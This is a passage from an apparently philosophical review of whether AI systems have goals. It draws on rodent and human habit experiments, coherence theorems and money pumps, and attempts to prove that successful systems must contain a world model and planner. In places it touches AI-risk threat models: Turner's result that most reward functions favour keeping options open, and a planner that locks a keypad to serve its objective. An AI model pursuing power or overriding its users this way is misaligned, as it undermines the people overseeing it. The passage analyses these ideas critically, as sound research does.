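A mouse that wants the cheese, and knows about the change, will go left in both new cases. The last row is more striking because the cheese is still usually on the right. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms use the pattern of which changes alter the mouse's rule for choosing to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. Even a single yes-or-no choice can change or fail to change, so this works in settings too simple for the approach of Orseau and colleagues, who compared how well goals and simple reactions account for a path.

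For Kenton and colleagues, a mouse that "knows about the change" may have learned of it through repeated trials. By that standard the system with stored values also passes, because it will press right once enough trials have turned out worse than those values predicted. Adams's test is stricter, since the animal has to change its behaviour before it has any new experience of what the action leads to. Either test can show that the system depends on consequences, but only Adams's can show whether it takes account of them when it acts.

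If learning stops, the stored-value system fails both. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, would pursue something different only if they were retrained. So the finished policy is generally not an agent by their definition, but the policy together with its training process is. They treat a thermostat and its design process the same way. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep working as before, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat.

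They regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goal-directedness, and it fits the dung beetle, whose behaviour makes sense as a product of evolution but not as a response to losing its ball of dung. But by the same reasoning, a bottle cap together with its designer would be an agent, because the designer would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. That is true, but we learn nothing about the cap from it. To predict what a system will do after it leaves the factory, we have to ask whether the system itself would adapt.

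*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is an internal ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. The planner has this ability, unlike the thermostat. But a world model like this doesn't rank outcomes, so a goal would require something more.

### Whether reinforcement learning gives a system goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that the kind of training makes the difference. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an output counts as an action if a system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state correlates with some feature of the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, because its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when its visual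 system is in that state.

Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets this condition too. Pictures of pandas produce a particular pattern of activity in the network, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda". Although AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

Butlin thinks reinforcement learning can supply what the image classifier AlexNet lacks. In training, AlexNet receives the correct answer after every picture, and its own answer has no effect on which picture comes next. A system that learns to play a video game receives only a score, and its moves change the situations it will face. To do well, it has to learn to produce outputs because of what they lead to later. He calls this *instrumental behaviour* and thinks it makes such systems agents.

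The standard learning rule shows how it happens. After each action, the system shifts the stored value Q(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in situation *s* in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the immediate reward, Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the stored value of the best action in the next situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a player can take a coin worth 1 or a key worth nothing, and the key opens a chest worth 10. All stored values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half the error to the stored value. The first time the player takes the key and opens the chest, the value of opening the chest rises to 5, while the key's value stays at 0. The second time, the error for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25. The coin's value can't exceed 1, so from then on the system chooses the key, even though taking it earns no immediate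 reward.

This system only stores values, so its key-grabbing would count as a habit in Adams's experiments. If the chest became worthless, the system would keep picking up keys for a while. Butlin's later work allows for this by distinguishing several forms of agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), he argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

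It seems better to distinguish two grades of having a goal than to draw a single line between systems that have one and systems that don't. In one clear sense, the first system takes the key in order to open the chest, since it would never have acquired the tendency otherwise. But the chest affected the system only during training, and when the system reaches for the key, only a number guides its choice. If we care about what a system will do when circumstances change, it is more useful to look for the second grade, in which the goal itself guides the choice.

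Butlin also holds that having a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning or selection, though he leaves testing this beyond machine learning to later work. Taken at face value, his requirement seems to exclude a route planner that an engineer wrote by hand, however promptly it switched roads. Hubinger and colleagues would include it, because they look only at the algorithm the planner now runs. A trained planner running the same algorithm would make the same choices in every situation, so it's hard to see how knowing the history would help anyone predict what either planner will do.

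### Why the tests are less reliable in people

Most of the clear results come from rodents, and tests in people have been much harder to interpret. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) recounts that de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining them, and failed each time.

Molinero and colleagues thought that a contingency test might succeed where devaluation had failed. They ran three preregistered experiments, with 254 students in the main analyses. The students could press a key or wait while a shape was on the screen. In training, a press earned coins with probability 0.6 and waiting earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, a press still earned coins with probability 0.6, but waiting earned them with probability 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3 and the best policy was to wait.

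Each student practised far more with one shape than with the other. In the largest experiment, they practised with one for 24 two-minute blocks over three days and with the other for six. By the end of training, students responded to both shapes about 91% of the time. In the test, this fell to 40% for the shape they had practised more and 38% for the other. None of the three experiments found that extra practice made people less flexible.

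The students may have formed no habits, or they may have formed a habit and overridden it. For the second possibility, Molinero and colleagues point to other research in which people trained in a similar way for three days and then responded under time pressure. They were slower to switch away from the overtrained response when they had half a second or less to respond, but not when they had four seconds. If the students did override a habit, people can pass the test with both a goal and a habit inside them, and the test detects only the one that controls the response.

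The students who kept pressing were not necessarily acting from habit either, since they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced coins. They had the right goal but a false belief, which looks the same from the outside as having no goal. Molinero and colleagues also criticise some earlier studies for treating people as habitual if they kept pressing when ΔP had fallen but was still positive. If pressing has no downside, a person who wants coins should press just as much when ΔP is 0.3 as when it is 0.6.

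Devaluation has a similar problem if the outcome hasn't really lost its value. One well-known study found that people who had trained for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day cut back. Later attempts failed to reproduce the difference. Two of the research teams noticed that most participants in both groups hadn't adjusted, and concluded that a single day of training on the task was enough to create a habit.

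Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the food because they knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. So the new experiment used money. In training, 107 students earned pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth the same amount. Then they received a message that gold would now reduce their winnings.

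With this stronger devaluation, 71 of the students cut back sharply on pressing for the devalued reward. Most of the other 36 cut back somewhat. If habits explained the difference, the students with more training should have adjusted less, but 40 of the 52 who trained for three days cut back sharply, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one. The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued reward as less unpleasant. The correlation between the effect on ratings and the effect on behaviour was 0.32, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data.

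The correlations are modest and come from analyses that the researchers hadn't preregistered, so failed devaluation probably isn't the whole explanation. They had also predicted that all the students would fall into one group. But the training result is hard to reconcile with the idea that one day of training had already made everyone as habitual as they could be.

Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe similar evidence from one of their experiments. People worked for two kinds of lemonade, and a picture associated with one kind made them work harder for it. The experimenters then made one lemonade taste foul. When participants had to drink the lemonade they earned straight after each block, the picture associated with the spoiled lemonade no longer had this effect. When they could take the bottles home, the effect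 returned in the second block.

Eder and Dignath conclude that habits aren't inherently insensitive to outcomes and differ from goal-directed actions only in degree. Habits can also serve larger goals. A man may open a beer after work without thinking about how it tastes, but he does so as part of a relaxing evening. Similarly, a network's habit of recommending motorways could be part of a larger process that aims at punctuality, so finding the habit wouldn't rule out that goal.

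### Testing machines

An experimenter has more control over a machine than over a human participant. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* outlines how a devaluation test could work on an AI agent built on a language model. First, the agent learns from experience which action earns which outcome. Then the experimenter either sets the reward for one outcome to zero in a separate phase, without telling the agent, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

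Neither is quite the same as making a rat dislike its food. Setting the reward to zero devalues the outcome only if the agent valued it for the reward. If the agent valued the outcome itself, or something else that went with it, it might carry on and look habitual, like the students who were saving their snacks. Telling the agent has the opposite problem. A language model has read a great deal about people who stop working for things they don't want, so it might stop because that is how such stories usually continue. The same paper warns that devaluation tasks are simple enough for a system to solve in many ways.

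A good test for an internal goal would separately vary the outcome, its value and the effects of the action, and would include changes that the agent is unlikely to have met in training. Researchers can also use probes to look for a representation of the goal directly, so at least in principle they don't have to infer it from the agent's choices.

### Goals that are spread over many parts

Anyone looking for a goal inside a system has to know what form it would take. This is easy in a conventional planner, where the objective is a line of code. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes to study goals as representations that have both a form and a meaning, as sentences do. This helps us ask what a goal is made of, but the representation may not be in one place.

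In the brain, a goal doesn't seem to be a single working part. According to Griffiths and colleagues, parts of the prefrontal cortex and the caudate nucleus track what actions cause, the orbitofrontal cortex tracks the current value of outcomes, and the amygdala links that value to the look and taste of particular foods. Mannella and colleagues propose that the nucleus accumbens then combines several sources of value and helps to select one of the outcomes represented in the prefrontal cortex. On their account, the selected outcome is the goal, but no single region both represents it and gives it its value. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* presents recordings from individual neurons in monkeys that also support different roles for different areas.

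Smith and Graybiel argue that habits depend on several brain regions working at once, including two that aren't directly connected, and that the brain monitors habits in real time even when they look automatic. The picture of a goal module competing with a habit module is therefore too simple for animals, and it may be too simple for neural networks, as Carlsmith suspects.

This is a serious problem for a definition that requires an explicitly represented objective, because it is unclear how scattered a representation can be before it stops being explicit. It is less serious for the broader view, which requires only that information about an outcome and its worth drives the choice. Researchers can test for that without locating the goal in a single place. In one experiment that Griffiths and colleagues describe, researchers left rats with a working orbitofrontal cortex and a working amygdala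 but disconnected the two. The rats responded as often and as quickly as before, but when one of the rewards lost its value, they could no longer change which one they worked for.

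## Do consistency theorems turn good decisions into goals?

The lever experiments test for a goal by working out what drives an animal's choices. Decision theory seems to offer a quicker way to find one in any system, whatever is inside it. The argument is that a good decision-maker doesn't waste things it cares about, and a system that never wastes such things must act as if it were maximising some utility function. That system then seems to have a goal, which is to get a high score on that function.

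The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to AI in 2007, and Yudkowsky later developed it. Such arguments are called *coherence arguments*, and a system is *coherent* if its choices fit a single utility function. If the reasoning works, we can tell whether a capable AI has a goal without examining its internals.

### Paying to go round in circles

The standard illustration is a *money pump*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. This person will pay a little for each swap to a fruit they prefer. If they start with an apple and £1, and each swap costs 1p, the first lap goes like this:

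| Swap | Fruit afterwards | Money left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | apple | 100p |
| apple for quince | quince | 99p |
| quince for pear | pear | 98p |
| pear for apple | apple | 97p |

After 33 laps the person has the same apple and only 1p left of the £1. Decision theorists say that a strategy is *dominated* if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Keeping the apple and the £1 dominates making the trades. If the person ranked the three fruits from best to worst, nobody could take their money this way.

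A ranking isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between gambles. It says that an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if, and only if, they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
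- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
- **Continuity.** If Y lies between X and Z, then a gamble on X or Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when X is unlikely enough.

We can work out an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose a route planner prefers being on time to being 20 minutes late, and being 20 minutes late to being an hour late. We can give being on time a utility of 1 and being an hour late a utility of 0. Then we offer the planner a choice between a certain 20-minute delay and a gamble between the other two outcomes. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a 60% chance of being on time, a 20-minute delay has a utility of 0.6. We can now predict that it will choose a road that is on time 70% of the time and an hour late otherwise over one that is always 20 minutes late, because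 0.7 is more than 0.6.

### The twitching robot

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a very capable AI will look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. If we could spot an inconsistency worth exploiting, the AI presumably could too. But he objects that this is uninformative, because everything looks like a maximiser of expected utility.

Take any policy at all. After each history of events *h*, give an action *a* the utility

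U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

and add up the utilities over time. Over ten steps the policy scores 10, and any run of ten steps that includes a different action scores at most 9. The policy therefore maximises this utility function perfectly, even if all it does is make a robot twitch on the floor.

(The construction needs a small repair if the robot's actions affect how long it lasts. One wrong move that kept it running for another hundred steps would cost 1 and then earn up to 100. A commenter who had co-written a paper with the same construction suggested paying nothing at all after the first departure from the policy.)

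The fruit trader's choices can be made consistent in the same way. The trader may like quinces best at the first step, pears at the second and apples at the third. Similarly, people pay to fly to Paris and then pay again to fly home, without being exploited. The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. If each outcome is a complete history of the universe, the apple at the start and the apple at the end are parts of different outcomes, so the trader can prefer one to the other without contradiction.

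Shah adds that the twitching robot could even be intelligent, since it might contain a part that predicts the world superbly but has no effect on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but the argument was supposed to rely only on the system's intelligence, not on assumptions about what people would build.

### Three repairs

One repair is to let utility depend only on *states*, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment. The theorem then rules out some patterns of choice. The fruit trader starts with an apple and 100p and pays for trades that leave it with an apple and 97p, so the second state must have the higher utility. That is possible if the trader dislikes having money, but if it also picks up a penny, no single utility function over states fits its choices.

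Shah replies that snapshots leave out much that people care about, and that nobody has shown that an AI must care only about snapshots. He also doubts that the restriction is enough unless the snapshots are coarse, since a detailed one could include a record of every twitch. The restriction also allows a twitching robot that is indifferent between all states, because such a robot maximises its utility whatever it does.

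A second repair is to allow only simple utility functions. Shah's construction is as long as the policy it describes, so for a policy that reacts arbitrarily to its observations, the utility function would be as unmanageably large as a look-up table. Shah grants that a system which explicitly represents a utility function will usually be goal-directed, because the function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the system.

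But simplicity excludes only the enormous tables. It doesn't exclude a robot that twitches because its motors are wired to a random number generator, which an engineer could build in an afternoon.

It also matters whether the simple functions assign utilities to outcomes or to histories. Suppose the left door leads to a room with three buttons that do nothing, and the right door leads to a room with three buttons that produce different outcomes. If we assign utilities at random to the four possible outcomes, the best one is behind the right door three times out of four. If we assign them to the six possible histories, which include which dead button the system pressed, each door is best half the time. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has proved general results for utilities over outcomes, in which most reward functions favour keeping options open. These results apply to a system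 whose utilities depend on where it ends up, which is the assumption Shah wanted somebody to defend.

The third repair is to ask what the system would do in other situations. Suppose the robot's left arm fetches an apple, its right arm fetches a pear, and it moves the left. Now swap the wires. If it wants apples it will move the right arm, while a robot that just twitches its left arm will now fetch pears. After enough swaps and gambles, an observer who has decided that the fruit is the outcome can catch the twitching robot in choices that no preference between apples and pears would explain. (Kenton and colleagues use the same kind of test to define an agent.)

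When a reviewer of his post raised this objection, Shah agreed that expected utility maximisation "is not vacuous" if we know what the system would do in other circumstances. He said he might have to change the post's title, perhaps to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk. But he thinks his main point still holds, because someone who knows only that an AI is intelligent doesn't know what it would do in other circumstances, such as with its wires swapped.

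The reviewer answered that limited resources are everywhere. Even an *E. coli* bacterium has to use energy efficiently, so the theorems should predict something about how it swims in search of food. Shah agreed that what counts as a resource is often obvious for a particular system, and that the theorems then have content. Their views seem to have ended up close. Once somebody has decided which outcomes and resources matter to a system, its consistency is a real, testable property, but that decision already includes most of what we mean by a goal.

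### When the description is worth using

Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah on LessWrong, agrees that we can describe the twitching robot as a maximiser, but thinks this is a poor description. A program that predicts the robot by printing "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one that models the whole universe and works out which twitch has the highest utility. Fernandez proposes that behaviour is goal-directed when describing the system as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. This is a version of the view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour.

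Shah thinks this fails as an argument about danger because it also applies to harmless systems. Many of his relatives have no better way to explain their laptops than to say the laptops are pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry about the laptops taking over the world. Fernandez replies that a mouse also fits the definition, and that a system's danger depends on how powerful an optimiser it is according to our best model of it.

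That is a sensible answer, but it barely relies on the theorem. We learn that a chess program has a goal by finding that "it plays to win" predicts its moves, and we could find that without von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. Fernandez expects that most systems more intelligent than people will be easiest to predict as maximisers, but that forecast needs its own support.

### Consistency as a pressure

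Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts page, thinks Shah asked for the wrong thing. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) points out that an argument can make some behaviours much more likely than others without ruling any out.

She also argues that a system's coherence depends on whether its behaviour fits the preferences and beliefs it really has, not on whether an observer can find a utility function to fit it. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is likely to drive off once its occupants settle their argument.

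Her other example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 a week by agreeing to go only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 a week for something no better than the $5 membership. An observer could say the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs the two differently each time, then it is losing $52 a year by its own standards and has a reason to change.

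Grace expects such changes to make systems more goal-directed on the whole. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting some elaborate sequence of red and blue balls for its own sake. With a fixed rate, it will waste less and so get further in one direction. By contrast, a company that expands into textiles under one chief executive and closes the textile business under the next doesn't get far with either plan.

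She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and still fail simple tests. Many people would take a guaranteed $1 million over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

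AI Impacts lists the conditions under which the pressure would change a system from within. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it worthwhile, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. An AI's makers might also alter them. Even then, one commenter suggested, a small patch may serve the system better than becoming consistent. The fruit trader could keep its circular preferences and refuse to make the same swap twice.

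### Ngo's answer to Grace

Ngo says he doesn't know what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, which is what the pressure is supposed to push agents towards. This is his objection, more than that Grace's claim is false. Grace moves from behaviour to internal preferences to escape Shah's construction. But a footnote suggests that an internal preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, and Ngo points out that this describes behaviour again.

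He compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and they clearly have something to do with real health, but we wouldn't know what it meant to say that a person has 40 of them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, liked the comparison but drew the opposite lesson. He said it would be a great advance if somebody proved that the best way to run an emergency ward was to act as if each patient had a number of health points, even though the proof took words like "damage" for granted. Ngo accepted that this could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he worried about an engineer then trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, without ever learning about cells or metabolism.

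Grace could use the devaluation experiments as a partial answer, though she doesn't. Researchers can change what an outcome is worth to a rat and see which brain regions the rat needs to respond to the change, so an internal preference can be more than a summary of past choices. But the theorems require a whole set of preferences, and nobody has done this for a whole set in a system as complicated as a person or a large neural network.

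Shah and Grace found in the same discussion that they mostly agreed. They distinguished between a system that *weakly* has goals, such as one that twitches because its urges flicker and conflict, and a system that *strongly* has them. Both think coherence arguments give some reason to expect a system to move from the first state to the second. Shah had been disputing the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. He doubted, for example, that a superintelligent expert system would necessarily care about anything.

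### Avoiding waste without a utility function

Shah argues that it is too easy to count as a maximiser. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that a system can avoid waste without being one. People cite several theorems for the claim that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy. Thornley checked these theorems and found that none of them states this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Arguments about bets that are certain to lose constrain an agent's beliefs, but not its preferences. The *complete class theorem* does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

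The remaining arguments are money pumps, which depend on further assumptions. Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it may well still have no preference, in which case it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and no single utility function can represent its preferences.

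A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, since it doesn't prefer either, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. It has lost a dollar. But it can protect itself with a rule: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Having turned down the egg with the dollar, it refuses the egg without. The rule never makes it act against a preference, because it doesn't prefer the plain egg to the album. (Thornley assumes that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them.)

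Commenters found a case where following the rule is a mistake. Suppose an agent turns down £50 for a 90% chance of £100, and loses. Someone then offers it £40. Because £40 is worse than the £50 it turned down, the rule requires it to refuse, leaving it with nothing. Thornley accepted this objection and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about how its gambles turned out.

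Others argued that an agent which keeps following the rule will eventually look as though it has complete preferences, and that decision theory is only about how agents look from outside. Thornley replied that this may take a very long time or never happen. After choosing the egg over the album, the agent must act as if it prefers the egg to a slightly damaged album, but it may still have no preference between the egg and an album with a dollar inside. In response to the claim about outside appearances, he argued that we can't predict whether an agent will stop trading fruit in circles until we have said whether it cares about fruit or about sequences of trades.

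This also explains how Shah can fit a utility function to any behaviour while Thornley describes an agent that no utility function fits. Shah defines the outcomes in whatever way makes the behaviour consistent, whereas Thornley fixes them in advance as eggs, albums and dollars.

The LessWrong editor Oliver Habryka thought completeness quite reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another commenter suggested two: an AI that copies human values, gaps included, and an AI for which comparing everything with everything else would take too many resources. Both seem plausible, but both would have goals. An agent with a gap between the egg and the album still wants both, and will go to some trouble to stop a thief. Thornley's argument shows that an agent can avoid waste without having a single utility function, but such an agent can still have goals.

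### Whether capable systems will avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides the argument into three claims and rejects all of them as they stand. One is that a trader can exploit any agent that breaks any of the four conditions, but nobody has shown this for continuity. For example, an agent that refuses to accept any risk of some disaster might pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of it and another penny to remove a one-in-a-billion chance, which may be odd but doesn't guarantee a loss.

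Another assumption is that advanced AI won't be exploitable. Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford, questions this using the example of company boards. On a board of three, Alice and Bob may prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol plan Y to plan Z, and Carol and Alice plan Z to plan X. The board's majority preferences are then circular, but companies with boards like this survive fierce competition. To exploit them, somebody would have to know their preferences and be able to offer the right sequence of deals, and such a person could often gain more by lying. Complete consistency also becomes computationally intractable if a system distinguishes enough possible situations.

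On the remaining claim, Bales agrees with Shah that we would learn nothing from knowing that an AI maximises expected utility unless we also knew something about its utility function. He would keep a weaker claim, that development pushes AI towards approximate consistency in the situations it meets most often.

A more recent comment under Shah's post gives a reason to think this push could be strong even without traders. Reinforcement learning often scores a system by later outcomes, and a strategy that goes in circles scores worse. An infinitely strong preference for particular histories of circular trades would also score badly, so training would remove it. The commenter concludes that Shah's objection fails.

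Someone else replied that the argument needs two parts. The first explains why outcomes are what matters to the agent, and the second works out what a competent agent that cares about outcomes will do. The point about training can fill in the first part, and Shah's complaint was only that people had left it blank. This seems right, and it means that the case for goals rests on how people train AI systems, not on the theorems. Good grades show only that the behaviour wastes little by the grader's standard. The device that stores "take A" also never wastes a trip, as long as A is the better road.

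### A system that already has preferences

The theorems are much more useful once we know that a system cares about certain outcomes. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs to choose between and infinitely many gambles. If the system meets the four conditions, ten numbers are enough to predict its choice between any two of those gambles.

The system itself can also learn something, even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a planner wants to save both time and money. On Monday it pays a £4 toll to save 5 minutes, and on Tuesday it declines a £2 toll that would have saved 10. If it had made the opposite choice on both days, it would have spent £2 less and saved 5 more minutes. It can avoid this mistake by valuing a minute at the same price on every trip. Any price between 20p and 80p would give it a better result by its own standards. This advice doesn't apply to the twitching robot, because it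 isn't trying to save anything.

The planner may have got its price for a minute from the driver, though. One driver asks it to value a minute at 30p and another at 70p, and it uses whichever figure it receives. Its choices are consistent on every trip. An observer who ignored the drivers' requests would see it refuse to pay a £5 toll that saves ten minutes on one trip, then pay the same toll for the same saving on the next, and would conclude that its preferences were inconsistent. As with the obedient mouse, the inconsistency disappears if we include the request in the outcome, and a single utility function fits all the trips. That function would fit equally well whether the planner wanted to please its drivers or wanted nothing.

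## Does success across many environments require a goal inside?

Consistency theorems apply even to a robot that only twitches, because a system can be consistent without achieving anything. Some researchers start from the stronger premise that a system succeeds in many different environments. This seems to require knowing how each environment works, aiming at some outcome and planning how to reach it. If somebody proved that it does, we could tell from a good enough record of a system's decisions that it contains a goal, without looking inside it.

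In 2019 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that such an architecture might have a world model and a goal, and search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. (Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser is similar, but requires only the search and the objective.)

Dovetail, a research group that works on this question, says in *Agent structure problem* that either answer would be useful. If the answer is yes, we can put a lower limit on how agent-like a system is just by measuring its performance. If it is no, some systems perform reliably in a wide range of environments without being agents, and the group expects these to be less dangerous.

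Garrabrant mostly doubted that anyone could find definitions that make the claim true, useful and faithful to the original question. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim true, but we would learn nothing from it.

### The look-up table

The most obvious problem is that a look-up table can copy any policy's behaviour without containing a planner or anything that represents an outcome.

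Garrabrant didn't count this as a direct counterexample, because somebody has to fill in the table, and the only way to do that may be to use something with an agent-like architecture. In his longer version of the claim, if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. The last of these covers a program that prints every possible table. With two possible actions and ten rows, a program a few lines long could print all 1,024 tables, but someone would still have to find any excellent one among them.

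The longer version is more plausible, but we learn less from it. The history of the device that stores "take A" includes the engineer who timed the roads, so the device fits the claim without having a goal of its own.

A table can also reproduce more than a planner's good decisions. If someone fills in a table by recording what the keypad-locking planner would do in every situation, the table will lock the keypad too, even though nothing in it represents punctuality.

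In practice, tables grow too fast for this to be a common worry. A program that works out its actions stays the same length however long it runs, but a table needs a row for every possible history. If a system receives one yes-or-no observation at each step, the number of possible histories doubles every time, reaching 1,024 after ten steps and about 1.1 trillion after 40. A table that covers all of the first 40 steps has about 2.2 trillion rows. At just one bit per row, it takes up 275 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, but step 100 alone needs more than 10^30 rows.

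We can therefore exclude tables by limiting the length of the program. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a 2025 post from a fellowship run by the researcher Alex Altair, calculates the limit. It counts a program as a table if the program stores some representation of every input and its output. If there are *N* inputs and all the entries are different, the best possible compression still needs

2*N* × log₂(2*N*) bits

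The minimum size of a table for 1,000 inputs is about 22,000 bits, or less than three kilobytes. If a shorter program gives the right output for all 1,000, it can't be a table. With only two possible outputs, each equally common, the minimum falls to about 13,000 bits.

The post describes this as a "very weak" selection theorem, meaning a result that lets us infer something about a system's structure from its performance. Showing that a system isn't a lookup table falls far short of showing that it has a goal. A commenter argues that nearly all real programs mix calculation with looking things up, and that which algorithm a program runs matters more than whether it is a table. This seems right about goals. A limit on program length excludes tables, but it favours rules of thumb. For example, "Head for the nearest motorway" is a shorter program than a planner, and it does well in every city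 where the motorways are free of delays.

### Altair's set-up

In April 2024 Altair sketched a setting in which somebody might eventually prove a stronger result. A policy and an environment take turns. The environment produces an observation, the policy updates its memory and returns an action, and the action changes the state of the environment. The score depends on that state, but the policy only ever sees the observations. The test then has four steps:

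1. Choose a class of environments and a class of policies. The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, "follow the left wall" would always find the exit.
2. Run every policy in every environment for *t* steps, and give each policy one overall score.
3. Discard every policy whose score falls more than δ short of the ideal.
4. Discard every policy with a description longer than *n*, which gets rid of the tables. (*n* has to leave enough room for a real agent, or nothing that remains will perform well.)

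Altair hopes that the surviving policies will mostly have agent structure, which has three supposed parts. A world model starts out ignorant and learns from observations, a planner finds candidate actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of the system's values determines which result it prefers. Suppose we could measure how much of this structure a policy π has, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. The desired theorem would then have the form

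struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

for every policy that survives. Ideally, ε would shrink towards zero as the runs got longer and the scores got closer to ideal. If it came to 0.2 for a network of a certain size, running time and score, we would know that the network had at least 0.8 of the structure of an agent without ever having examined it.

As Altair says, this isn't yet even a conjecture, because most of the symbols are undefined. Nobody has specified the class of environments or how to measure struct, and some policies may perform perfectly with no agent structure at all. Altair would find a proof of that equally exciting.

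A thermostat shows why struct is hard to define. Suppose every room has one switch that warms it and one that cools it, but which is which varies from room to room. A short program that reaches 20 degrees in every room has to try a switch and remember what happened. After that, it only needs to press the warming switch when the room is below 20 degrees. To succeed across many rooms, the program needs a memory and a tiny world model, but hardly a planner. A definition of struct would have to settle whether the number 20 counts as a representation of the program's values, which is more or less the question the theorem was supposed to answer.

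Even if Altair's hope comes true, the theorem would show that a successful system has some goal, but not that this goal is the one used to score it. Altair points out that a policy may do well by one utility function while trying to increase another that is sufficiently similar.

### Wentworth's version

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, starts with a system that robustly steers faraway parts of the world into a small set of possible states, a premise closer to Soares's idea of wanting. He wants to show that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or optimises harder.

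"Search" here means a component that can take in any of a wide range of problems and return a plan that solves the one it receives, whether or not it tries out actions one by one. The component must also be *modular*, so that almost no information passes between it and the rest of the system except the problem and the plan. The world model must be similarly separate. The claim is therefore about structure, and Wentworth gives no credit to theorems that show only how a system behaves, such as coherence theorems.

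A search component like this is in effect a goal-conditioned policy inside the system, so even a full proof would not show where the component gets the problems it solves. The rest of the system might always send it the same problem, or it might pass on whatever the user typed.

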